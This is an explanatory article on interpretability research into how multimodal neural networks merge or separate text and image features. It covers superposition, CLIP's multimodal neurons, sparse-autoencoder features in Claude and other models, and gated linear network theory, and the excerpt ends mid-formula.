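# Why neural networks merge text, images and symbols into shared features, and when they keep them apart

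## What does it mean for a network to share a feature between text and images?

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list from the one before. The list a layer produces for a given input is called its activation, and each position in the list belongs to one neuron. Many current models take inputs in several forms, or modalities, such as written text, photographs and sound. A photograph of a dog and the word "dog" are very different as raw data, but deep inside a network their activations can overlap a great deal, or hardly at all. Researchers speak of a shared feature when the two overlap, but they use the phrase for several different properties, and a network can have one of them without the others.

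An activation of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and much of the research on how networks work internally assumes that concepts correspond to directions in that space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a standard account. Suppose "dog" has the direction w₁ and "car" the direction w₂, both of length one. An input with an amount x₁ of dog and x₂ of car produces the activation x₁w₁ + x₂w₂. To recover the amount of dog, a later layer (or a researcher) multiplies the activation by w₁ position by position and adds up the results. If the two directions are at right angles, the sum is exactly x₁. A direction that represents one property in this way is called a feature.

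A feature can be spread across several neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Suppose two features are each stored on their own neuron, and both feature directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the two directions are still at right angles and no information is lost.

Networks can also store more features than they have dimensions. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other, but five can fit if they overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions. When all five were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored extra ones at overlapping angles. This is called superposition, and it causes interference,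 which means that a readout for one feature picks up a trace of the others. Because superposition makes single neurons hard to interpret, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Below, "unit" means either one neuron or one such dictionary entry.

### Three ways to build a model that takes text and images

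A contrastive model such as OpenAI's CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, each of which outputs a single vector called an embedding. Training makes the embeddings of a picture and its own caption similar and those of mismatched pairs dissimilar. The model produces a similarity score and does not generate text. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) divide the space containing both encoders' outputs into a subspace for information common to both modalities, one for information specific to images, and one for information specific to text.

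Engineers usually build models that write about images by combining a language model already trained on text with a vision encoder already trained on images (often CLIP's), then training the pair further on images with text. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) calls this recipe late fusion. In the simplest version, which *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) illustrates with LLaVA, a thin projector converts the encoder's output into vectors of the size the language model accepts. These vectors go in front of the text as if they were extra words, and neither the encoder nor the language model changes.

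A native multimodal model trains on several modalities from the start. In the setup that *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes, the network cuts each image into patches, maps each patch to a vector, and interleaves those vectors with text tokens (words or pieces of words) in one sequence. A single transformer, the standard architecture of language models, learns to predict the next text token from this sequence. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports a growing shift towards mixing modalities early and lists Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama 4 among its examples.

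"Native" describes when a model begins training on its modalities together, not what form the images take when they reach the transformer. A native model can still have a vision encoder, since a team could train the encoder and the language model together from the first step. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (Ogata and Nakashima, 2026) sorts models by what the transformer receives: features from a dedicated encoder, discrete codes that stand for pieces of an image (as in Meta's Chameleon), or barely processed patches. Gemma 4 12B takes the third kind of input, and *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) describes it as a "unified, encoder-free" model.

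### Five senses of "shared"

Confusion over terms causes practical problems. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that all claim to align concepts across models or modalities. The methods were optimising different objectives under the same name, and success on one objective did not reliably lead to success on another. Five senses of "sharing a feature" are enough to describe the evidence on text and images.

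Two modalities share *parameters* if the same weights process both, which can be checked from the architecture without an experiment. CLIP's image and text encoders are separate networks. In a native model, word tokens and image tokens usually pass through the same layers. A mixture of experts is one halfway case. Each of its layers contains many sub-networks, and a router activates a few of them for each token, so words and image patches may pass through different weights in the same layer. Even fully shared weights don't determine whether the modalities share features in the other four senses, because the same weights can send different inputs to quite different regions of the space.

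Text and images share a *unit* if one neuron or dictionary entry is active on the same concept in both forms, which can be tested by feeding in both. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an SAE entry in the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 that was active on prose about eyes in several languages, on the eyes of a face made of keyboard characters, and on the circles that draw eyes in SVG, a code for vector graphics. An @ sign alone did not activate it; the preceding lines had to establish a drawing. All of these inputs reach the model as text, so the example shows sharing between kinds of symbol, not between text and pixels. For dictionaries trained on image and text embeddings, Dhimoïla and Fel's group call an entry bimodal if it activates on both modalities and unimodal if it activates on only one. A modality split occurs when a single concept activates different entries depending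 on the modality.

Checking whether a single neuron responds to both text and images can mislead, because a neuron is only one axis of the activation space. If the word "dog" produces activations of (1, 1) on two neurons and a photograph of a dog produces (1, −1), the first neuron responds equally to both, but the two directions are at right angles.

Sharing a *direction* is a stricter condition, and there are two ways to test it. The first is to estimate the concept's direction separately in each modality, for instance by subtracting the average activation of texts without dogs from that of texts with dogs, and then take the cosine of the angle between the text and image directions. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. The second is to train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier that reads one property from activations, on one modality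 and test it on the other without refitting. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who study pairs of languages in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, call the property behind a successful transfer "coordinate alignment", or "alignment" for short.

Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, ran the carried-probe test inside single vision encoders. They turned class names such as "horse" into pictures of the written word and fed these and ordinary photographs through the same weights. They then trained a classifier on one kind of image and tested it on the other, and did the same in reverse. In CLIP's image encoder, which has about a billion parameters, transfer began to rise noticeably only in the last tenth of the layers. In DINO and MAE, two encoders of similar size that had learned from images without captions, it stayed near baseline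 at every depth. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of image worked well in both encoders, so each encoder held the class information for photographs and written words but did not encode it along shared directions, even though the same weights processed both. A DINO model with seven billion parameters, trained on four times as many images, showed clear transfer in its deep layers.

A *subspace* is the set of all combinations of some group of directions, as a plane is the set of all combinations of two. To compare text and images, researchers find the k directions along which text activations vary most, do the same for images, and compute the principal angles between the two resulting subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each further angle is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular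 to those already chosen. An angle of zero means the subspaces share a direction, and *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) counts the zero angles to get the number of shared dimensions. Ogata and Nakashima instead average the cosines of the angles, which gives 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. With k = 20, the average between images and text in Gemma 4 12B started at 0.06, no more than random subspaces would give, rose to 0.53 at layer 19, and fell again. In Chameleon, which also runs both modalities through one transformer, it never rose above 0.091.

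The remaining kind of sharing is *geometric similarity*, in which the same items are near each other in both modalities, whatever coordinates each uses. To measure it, we start with N items that exist in both forms, such as photographs and their captions. For each item n, we find its k nearest neighbours among the texts, N_T(n), and among the images, N_I(n). The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average fraction of neighbours that the two lists share, |N_T(n) ∩ N_I(n)| / k, over all items. The score never uses the distance from a text to an image, so it works even for two separate networks with different numbers of dimensions. Unrelated lists would still share about k/(N − 1) of their neighbours by chance. Doshi and colleagues used k = 10 and N = 2,048, which gives a chance score of about half a percent.

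### Two arrangements with the same neighbours

A small example shows how much these senses can differ. It has two concepts, dog and car, and four scenes, each with a caption and a photograph. Each scene contains some amount of each concept, and the network has four neurons to store these amounts.

In the *marker arrangement*, the first coordinate represents dog and the second represents car, for both texts and images. The third coordinate is 1 for every text, and the fourth is 1 for every image. In the *block arrangement*, texts use the first two coordinates and images use the last two. Doshi and colleagues use blocks in their theoretical model of a bilingual network, where a message m becomes (m, 0) in one language and (0, m) in the other.

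| Scene (dog, car) | Marker: text | Marker: image | Block: text | Block: image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog alone (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Dog, distant car (1, 0.3) | (1, 0.3, 1, 0) | (1, 0.3, 0, 1) | (1, 0.3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0.3) |
| Car alone (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Car, distant dog (0.2, 1) | (0.2, 1, 1, 0) | (0.2, 1, 0, 1) | (0.2, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.2, 1) |

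Every item in a column has the same marker, so the marker cancels out of the distances between them. In all four columns, the two dog scenes are 0.3 apart, the two car scenes are 0.2 apart, and any dog scene is more than 1 away from any car scene. Each item therefore has the same neighbours in the same order in every column, and the mutual nearest-neighbour score between text and images is a perfect 1 in both arrangements.

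A probe trained on the four texts to tell dog scenes from car scenes can use the weights (1, −1, 0, 0). Its score is then the amount of dog minus the amount of car, which gives 1, 0.7, −1 and −0.8. Images in the marker arrangement get the same scores, so the probe classifies them all correctly. In the block arrangement, the probe can do no better than guess, because every image scores 0. The third and fourth coordinates were zero on all the training texts, so ordinary training, which penalises needless weights, puts no weight on them. The cosine between the text and image directions for "dog" is 1 with markers and 0 with blocks, as is the subspace overlap after subtracting each modality's average.

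Text and images can share a subspace without using the same directions for the same concepts. If the markers stay the same but images swap the first two coordinates, so that car comes first and dog second, text and images still vary in the same plane, with an overlap of 1. The neighbours are also unchanged, but the text probe now gets every image wrong.

The marker can also make a probe trained on text fail on images. Suppose the probe has to detect whether the amount of dog exceeds one half. Since the third coordinate is 1 on every text, the probe can use it to set the threshold, with weights (1, 0, −0.5, 0) and a cut at zero. On images that coordinate is 0, so the threshold drops from one half to zero and the probe classifies the car with a distant dog as a dog scene. The probe's direction is still right, and subtracting each modality's average activation corrects the error, so a probe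 that fails on the other modality's raw activations is worth testing again on centred ones.

Real models contain something like the marker. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) defines it for embeddings as the direction between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. In contrastive models, separation along this direction is a large part of what researchers call the modality gap. In language models with vision input, *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe could tell image tokens from text tokens without error before the language model's first layer. The average cosine was 0.21 between tokens of the same modality and 0.02 across modalities. These results don't distinguish between the two arrangements, because in the block arrangement the average image and text embeddings also differ and a linear probe also separates the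 modalities perfectly.

Training need not favor one arrangement over the other either. In the block arrangement, a later layer that has learned from both modalities can use the weights (1, −1, 1, −1) to compute the amount of dog minus the amount of car for both texts and images. The network then gives the same answers as it would with markers, so the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is also the same. Contrastive models are an exception at their last step, because their loss compares image embeddings with text embeddings directly, and pure blocks would give every image-text pair a similarity of zero. Their earlier layers are not directly constrained in this way.

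Doshi and colleagues found the same freedom in small transformers trained on pairs of artificial languages that shared an abstract grammar but had different words and low-level rules. When no sentence mixed the two languages, more training data made the geometry of their representations more similar, but a probe trained on one language never worked well on the other. The networks could fit the data while keeping the languages in separate coordinates, so when a real model merges two modalities, the cause must be the path of training, the network's capacity, the composition of the data, the loss or the architecture.

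## Which single neurons and features respond to one entity in every form?

The best-known example comes from the human brain. In 2005 Quian Quiroga and colleagues published recordings from single neurons in epilepsy patients, who had electrodes implanted to monitor seizures. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes one of these neurons, which fired for seven different pictures of Jennifer Aniston but not for 80 pictures of other celebrities, landmarks and animals. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. Even among selective neurons, only a minority respond to both a picture and a name. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) report that 314 of 1,415 neurons or small clusters of neurons responded to exactly one of the pictures shown.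 Only 86 of the 314 also responded to the written name.

### Spider-Man in CLIP's image encoder

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues found similar neurons in CLIP. They examined the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four CLIP models, concentrating on the mid-sized RN50-x4.

They probed each neuron by finding which images in a large dataset activated it most, and which English words did when shown as images of text. They also used feature visualization, which adjusts the pixels of an image step by step to make the neuron's activation as high as possible. This tends to produce a muddled image when a neuron responds to several kinds of picture, so they added a version that steers the result towards a chosen theme, such as faces, logos or lettering.

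Neuron 244, known as the Spider-Man neuron, responded to photographs of people in Spider-Man costume, comic-book drawings of the character, and an image of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues compared it with a person-detecting neuron from Inception v1, an older image classifier trained without captions. That neuron responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

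The label "Spider-Man neuron" is slightly too narrow. Neuron 244 also responded to photographs of real spiders, spider-themed icons, and heroes and villains from half a century of Spider-Man films and comics. Goh and colleagues compare such neurons to topics, with activation highest for the central subject and falling gradually for things associated with it. The human neurons also show some response to associated things. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

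Besides people and characters, there were neurons for regions of the world, emotions, religions, holidays, brands, art styles, colors, periods of time and fictional universes. A yellow neuron responded to the color and to images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". Region neurons responded to place names, flags, architecture, clothing and wildlife, and many also responded to their region on an unlabelled world map. Judging by the words that activated each neuron most, about 4% of the neurons in the layer were regional.

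Different trained models have neurons for different entities. Donald Trump was the only person for whom the group found a neuron in every CLIP model. Every model had a neuron for Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom and seemed to represent it with a neuron for Europe instead.

### How clean were the responses?

Goh and colleagues checked an apparently random sample of 50 neurons from the layer and judged 76% of them interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 88%. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and the researchers could not make sense of the remaining 6%. The 76% is the share of neurons with a meaning that a person can describe, not the share that respond to both pictures and words.

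The researchers studied the Trump neuron most closely. They collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees, and a person sorted them into categories without seeing the activations. Of the images that activated the neuron more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% were related to Trump. Photographs of Mike Pence and Steve Bannon also activated it, but less strongly.

A test of this kind measures precision, the fraction of strongly activating images that show the right subject, but not recall, the fraction of images of the subject that activate the neuron. To get a rough sense of recall, the group searched for images of various public figures speaking at a microphone and compared how strongly each person's photographs activated the neuron. Trump's photographs activated it far more strongly than the others did.

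What a neuron represents can also depend on how strongly it activates. One neuron responded most to the word "Ghana", and its strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. Its medium activations, which are much more common, mostly tracked the ethnicity of the people in the picture. A researcher who looked only at the top images would have missed this.

Some of the mixed neurons seem to be mixed because of spelling. One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Goh and colleagues call such neurons "conjoined" because their concepts overlap superficially in one form, here writing, and then generalize in different directions. They couldn't rule out coincidence. If the effect is real, reading words from pixels can merge concepts that share only a few letters.

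CLIP represents most of the people it recognizes with combinations of neurons, not a dedicated neuron for each person. The Trump neuron, for instance, helps represent Pence. Even a combination can be hard to find. OpenAI reported in its announcement of the results that CLIP could often identify a photograph as being from San Francisco, and sometimes the neighborhood, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron and no simple combination such as "California" plus "city". Searching one neuron at a time will therefore undercount shared features.

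### The words were pictures too

Every neuron in the study is in CLIP's image encoder. The "text" that activated neuron 244 was an image of the word "spider", which passed through the same layers as a photograph of a spider and never involved CLIP's text encoder. The neuron therefore shows one encoder merging pictures of a thing with pictures of its name, which also helps explain how a handwritten label can mislead CLIP about an object. Although these results are often described as CLIP joining vision and language, they don't show that the two encoders store the concept in the same way.

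Goh and colleagues suggest that the merging inside the image encoder comes from the captions. Captions are about people, places and moods, and an image encoder can match them only if it develops visual counterparts of those topics. The contrastive loss may not be essential, since a version of CLIP from earlier experiments learned by predicting text word by word, and its features looked much the same. Captions may be only one source of this merging, because Karki and colleagues also saw transfer between photographs and written words in a large encoder trained without captions.

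The merging was partial even within the one encoder. Some neurons responded to spelling, such as one that detected words ending in "-ing". Arabic, Chinese and Japanese writing activated the neurons for the matching regions, but the group found no case in which a word in a non-Latin script activated neurons for its meaning.

The activations for written words also shared a large component, much like the marker in the earlier four-neuron example. To compare words, the researchers drew each one as black letters on white, took the activation, and subtracted the average over 10,000 words. Without the subtraction, the activations for two different words could have a cosine similarity of about 0.98, because both were black letters on white. After subtracting the average, the researchers found that the nearest neighbors of "France" included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis".

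### The Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet

Three years later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported evidence spanning typed text and images in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic that also accepts images. They used activations from the middle of the network, where they expected to find abstract features.

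Each dictionary entry i has a reading direction rᵢ and a threshold bᵢ. For a model activation x, the entry's own activation is

fᵢ = max(0, rᵢ · x + bᵢ).

Each entry also has a writing direction dᵢ, and the autoencoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ, where c is a constant vector. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes activity so that most entries stay at zero on any input. The group trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations.

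One entry in the largest dictionary responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. To check how specific it was, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly 1,000 texts that activated it on a scale from irrelevant to a clean match. The strongest activations were nearly all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and tourist sights. When the researchers fed in the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, this entry had the highest average activation of any entry. When they held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model being studied began to describe itself as the bridge.

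The entry also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text. This is stronger evidence of sharing than the Spider-Man neuron, partly because the two inputs are different modalities, since Claude receives typed text as tokens rather than as images of letters.

Training the dictionary only on text also matters, because it makes the result a version of the carried-probe test. In the block arrangement, the bridge entry of a text-only dictionary would respond no more to a photograph of the bridge than to any other photograph. A dictionary trained on both modalities would provide weaker evidence, since a single entry could learn to detect "bridge" from two separate sets of coordinates. An entry becomes active when rᵢ · x exceeds its threshold, so the text and image directions need to overlap but don't have to coincide, and the size of the overlap is still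 unknown.

A search of single neurons would probably have missed features like this. In a random subset of features from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no neuron in any earlier layer that correlated above 0.3 with them. Some language models may have neurons for individual people. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) lists a candidate for each of 48 people, including Abraham Lincoln and Barack Obama, but marks only some as trustworthy. These are neurons for names in text, and the list doesn't show whether pictures of the same people would activate them.

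### What a few examples leave open

Templeton and colleagues chose the bridge and its companion examples because they were easy to interpret, and they state that the examples are not representative. The specificity ratings covered only text. For images, the evidence was a handful of pictures shown beside each feature. Those pictures can't establish how often the bridge feature responds to pictures without the bridge, or how often it misses pictures of the bridge. The researchers had trouble measuring how often features miss their subject even in text.

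The dictionaries were incomplete too. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary, and 65% of that dictionary's entries never activated on a sample of ten million tokens. A concept had an even chance of getting its own entry when its frequency in the data was roughly one over the number of working entries. Landmarks mentioned less often than the famous bridge might have no entry to test.

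The number of entries per concept also depends on the size of the dictionary. A single San Francisco entry in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two entries in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Finding one feature per entity is therefore partly a result of the dictionary's size, and a larger dictionary could in principle split an entry by modality as well as by topic.

Anthropic researchers have since used features like the "eyes" one described earlier to change text-based drawings. They found a "smile" feature using ordinary sentences. When they steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against this feature, the model drew a frowning face in vector code. Steering with the same feature also turned a smile made of keyboard characters into a frown. A feature found in prose can therefore change drawings as well as respond to them, but these are again selected cases.

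### How many features are shared?

Two studies from 2026 try to count such features in language models with a vision encoder attached. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) had already reported neurons in such models that are active on both images and text, usually for a consistent concept. The 2026 studies used dictionaries trained on image and text activations together, so no single entry passes as strict a test as the bridge feature did.

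In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) studied four layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. For each dictionary entry, they collected the ten image samples and ten text samples that best represented it. One model described the active image regions. A second model summarized the images and the text separately, then judged whether the two summaries agreed. An entry for Big Ben passed this test because its image regions showed an ornate clock tower and its text samples repeated the name.

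The first three columns of figures below are for a standard dictionary, and the last is for the group's own variant, which adds penalties that push each entry to cover one coherent region of an image. The shares with one common meaning are the product of the two rates that Liao and colleagues report.

| Layer | Entries with both an image and a text meaning | Of those, meanings agree | All entries with one common meaning | Same share, variant dictionary |
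|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 29% | 23% | 24% |
| 10 | 77% | 33% | 25% | 18% |
| 15 | 68% | 32% | 22% | 14% |
| 20 | 66% | 31% | 20% | 18% |

Most entries were active on both images and text, but only about a third of those had the same meaning in both, so counting all of them would overstate the sharing by a factor of about three. One entry in the variant dictionary, for example, responded to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text. Some of the mismatches may be noise, because the method takes an entry's top text samples even if text barely activates it. The last column also shows that the share at layer 15 fell from 22% to 14% although the language model was the same, so the figure depends on the dictionary as well as the network.

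Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, found a much lower number for LLaVA-NeXT-8B. They examined the first 5,000 of about 131,000 entries in a dictionary for layer 24 and labelled 2,291 as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal (about 5% of those labelled). An entry counted as multimodal if its image description and its text description had a cosine similarity above 0.8 according to two embedding models. The count rose to 223 with a cutoff of 0.7 and dropped to 23 with a cutoff of 0.9. The descriptions also weren't independent, because the model that wrote them saw the accompanying question and answer when it described image regions, and the accompanying image when it described text. This could make the two descriptions more alike than the entry's responses warrant.

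## Why does gradient descent tend to favour a shared route over separate ones?

When a network can fit its data equally well by merging text and images or by keeping them apart, learning speed can decide which it does. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes all the weights a little at a time in the direction that reduces the error fastest. An arrangement that forms quickly can therefore remove the error before a slower one has developed. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) analysed a case in which the shared arrangement forms faster and calculated how much faster.

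### A network with switches

Their model is a gated deep linear network. Each layer of a linear network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. A stack of these layers can compute only what a single matrix could, but it learns in a more complicated way, and mathematicians can often solve its learning equations exactly. Saxe and colleagues added gates that switch parts of the network on or off for each input, so that it can compute nonlinear functions. A standard ReLU neuron similarly acts as a linear neuron with its own switch, since it outputs w·x when that number is positive and zero otherwise. In the gated model, however, the researchers set the switches for every example in advance, and training changes only the weights.

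The network has M input domains, each with its own bank of input neurons, and M output domains. With M = 2, the inputs could be photographs and written words, and the outputs could be two answer formats. Each example uses one input domain and one output domain, so there are M² possible routes. Gates shut off all the other domains, and the signal passes through the input weights of its domain, then the hidden weights, then the output weights of the target domain. The mapping is the same on every route, so a given item has the same correct answer whichever domains are used.

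Several solutions reach zero error on this task. Each route could have its own set of hidden weights, small groups of routes could share a set, or all M² routes could share one. P is the number of routes that share a set, so it is 1 with no sharing and M² with full sharing.

Domains that share a hidden layer can still use separate coordinates within it, as in the block arrangement described earlier. One simulation had seven input domains, four items and 64 hidden units. That was enough room to store each domain separately, which would have needed at most 28 dimensions. Starting from small random weights, the network still learned to give each item the same activation whichever domain it came from.

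### Why shared weights learn faster

The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum with one term for every route through that matrix. Each term combines the error at the end of the route with the strength of the route's other layers. A matrix shared by a hundred routes therefore gets a hundred terms, which point in the same direction and add up because all the routes have the same mapping.

The layers also speed up each other's learning. When all the weights are close to zero, the gradients are tiny and learning is slow, but as one layer's weights grow, the gradients for the other layers increase. A route with a small early advantage can therefore gain a large lead. Once the shared route produces the right answers, little error remains, so the slower routes receive little gradient. Saxe and colleagues describe this as a race between pathways.

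To put numbers on it, they split each weight matrix into independent channels, each with a single strength (its singular value). B₁ is the strength of a channel in the input and output weights, which they assume start out equal, and B₂ is its strength in the hidden weights. If training covers all M² routes equally often, the strengths change as follows:

τ dB₁/dt = (√P / M²) · B₁B₂ · (S − B₁²B₂D)

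τ dB₂/dt = (P / M²) · B₁² · (S − B₁²B₂D)

Here τ sets the time scale, S measures how strongly the channel's input correlates with the correct output, and D is the variance of the input. The last bracket is the remaining error, which reaches zero when the three layers together have the right strength.

The factors in front come from counting routes. Each route is active on 1/M² of the examples, so hidden weights that carry P routes learn from P/M² of the examples. Those P routes connect √P input domains to √P output domains, so each input or output matrix carries only √P routes.

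| Domains (M) | Routes sharing hidden weights (P) | Factor for outer layers (√P/M²) | Factor for hidden layer (P/M²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |

Full sharing multiplies the factor by 100 in the hidden layer and by 10 in the outer layers when there are ten domains, but only by 4 and 2 when there are two. The overall gain falls between the hidden-layer and outer-layer figures because the layers grow together. Solving the equations for equal, very small starting weights shows that the fully shared route takes off about 24 times sooner than a separate one with ten domains, but only about 2.5 times sooner with two.

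The equations also predict that hidden weights end up P^¼ times as strong as outer weights, or √M times as strong with full sharing. Simulations with seven domains matched this prediction well, particularly for the strongest channels.

### When sharing wins

Gradient descent favours a shared route only if the starting weights are small. Saxe and colleagues trained the same network from starting weights of different scales. It learned the training examples every time, but only small starting weights led to a shared representation and to correct answers on routes the network had never trained on. Large random weights already give each domain its own rich set of activations, so the network can fit the examples with little change to its internal representations. Theorists call this the lazy or neural tangent kernel regime, and here it preserved the separation created by the random weights.

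For a shared route to win, training also has to connect enough of the domains. Suppose each input domain trains with only K of the M output domains. Hidden weights shared by all the trained routes then get KM times the gradient of hidden weights reserved for one route, but the outer layers gain only a factor of K, which is no gain when K is 1. In simulations with ten domains, sharing won reliably once training covered about 40% of the routes, or four outputs per input.

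That 40% comes from particular simulations and can't be assumed to hold for two modalities. With M = 2, training each input on one output already covers half the routes. But if photographs lead only to one output and words only to the other, no example connects photographs with words. Similarly, Doshi and colleagues never mixed their two artificial languages in one sentence.

The last condition is that the routes require the same mapping. Otherwise, their gradient terms point in different directions, and a shared matrix loses some or all of its advantage.

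### Tests on digits and photographs

Saxe and colleagues then tried more realistic data, MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). They made each input domain by rotating all the images by the same angle or scrambling their pixels in the same way, and each output domain by shuffling the ten class labels in a fixed way.

The largest MNIST version had 100 pixel scrambles and 100 label shuffles, for 10,000 possible routes. The CIFAR version had 40 rotations and 40 label shuffles, for 1,600 routes. Each input domain had its own linear encoder and each output domain its own linear decoder, with one shared hidden layer of 128 units between them. The CIFAR images first passed through the early part of an image classifier that the researchers had already trained and frozen.

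Each experiment had ten runs with different random seeds. Accuracy on the trained routes was always high. Accuracy on untrained routes became about as high once training covered roughly 40% of all routes, but again only when the starting weights were small. In two MNIST versions of the experiment with 40 domains, replacing the linear units with leaky ReLU units, a common nonlinear type, lowered the threshold to about 25%.

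These results show that the effect doesn't depend on four artificial items or on perfectly linear layers. But every domain contained altered copies of the same images, and the network's design determined which encoder and decoder it used.

*Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) found that networks trained on several tasks learned faster when the tasks had more similar internal representations, but were then less able to perform the tasks at the same time. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) treats this trade-off as an optimization problem in which the best amount of sharing depends on how much a system gains from working in parallel. The drawback doesn't appear in the routing task because only one route is active at a time.

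### From routing tasks to text and images

None of the race experiments used text, so applying the theory to models that combine text and images is an inference. The theory fits a native multimodal model that starts from small random weights reasonably well, but not a model built by late fusion, because its language model and vision encoder have already developed their own representations before training joins them.

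The size of the advantage is also uncertain. A model that reads text and images but writes only text has two routes into one output, so by the counting rule a shared layer gets at most twice the gradient of a separate one. The advantage grows if both modalities are used for many tasks, such as naming, counting and translating, because each task adds a route from each modality. It shrinks if one modality is rare in the data, because the theory assumes that training uses all routes equally often. Even a model that runs both modalities through the same layers may barely merge them, as Chameleon's low subspace overlap showed.

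### When the network learns its own gates

Fixed gates are the most artificial part of the theory, and two later studies removed them. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary ReLU networks, in which training the weights also determines when each neuron switches on, with gated linear networks that had different fixed gates.

One of the tasks had both a linear and a nonlinear solution. The ReLU network followed whichever gated network learned faster, and in some cases it learned the nonlinear solution even though a linear one would have worked. This supports the idea that learning speed determines which arrangement a network ends up with, even when that arrangement isn't the simplest.

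In the main task, the network received an item and a context and had to list the item's properties. Some properties were the same in every context, and others applied in only one. With three contexts, no neuron specialized in a single context. The network behaved like a gated network with one pathway that was always on and three more that were each on in two of the three contexts. A gated network with one pathway per context learned more slowly.

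The network reused pathways more as the number of contexts grew. With C contexts, it had the common pathway and C others, each active in C − 1 contexts. Jarvis and colleagues confirmed this pattern for three, four and five contexts. When they added a second hidden layer, every neuron in the first was active for all the examples.

The network shared units across contexts, but those units did not each stand for one concept. A pathway that was on in two contexts also produced some wrong properties, which the other pathways had to cancel. The experiment was also easier than merging modalities, because each item activated the same input neuron in every context, so the network did not have to learn that two unlike inputs, such as a photograph and a word, meant the same thing.

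Learned gates can also lead to separation. Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, trained a network with two weight matrices, each multiplied by an adjustable gate. Two tasks alternated in long blocks and required unrelated (orthogonal) outputs to the same input. The gates changed faster than the weights, and a penalty kept the gates positive and bounded.

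Each matrix gradually specialized in one task, and the gates learned to switch between them. Without the fast, bounded gates, both matrices kept changing to fit the current task and overwrote what they had learned about the other task. Gradient descent therefore doesn't always favour sharing. This setup differs from the routing task in two ways, because its tasks had no common mapping and were trained in blocks, and the result doesn't show which difference mattered more.

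### When the mappings only partly agree

Photographs and text rarely require exactly the same outputs. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a formula for what happens when the required outputs only partly agree. They consider objects that are either square or circular and either red or blue. The network has one shape direction among red objects and another among blue ones, and the formula describes how large the cosine between the two, α, becomes during training.

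The same cosine can be calculated for the raw inputs and for the target outputs. Each cosine α converts into a disagreement ratio ν = (1 − α)/(1 + α), which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for directions at right angles. In a two-layer linear network, the cosine ends up at

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)),

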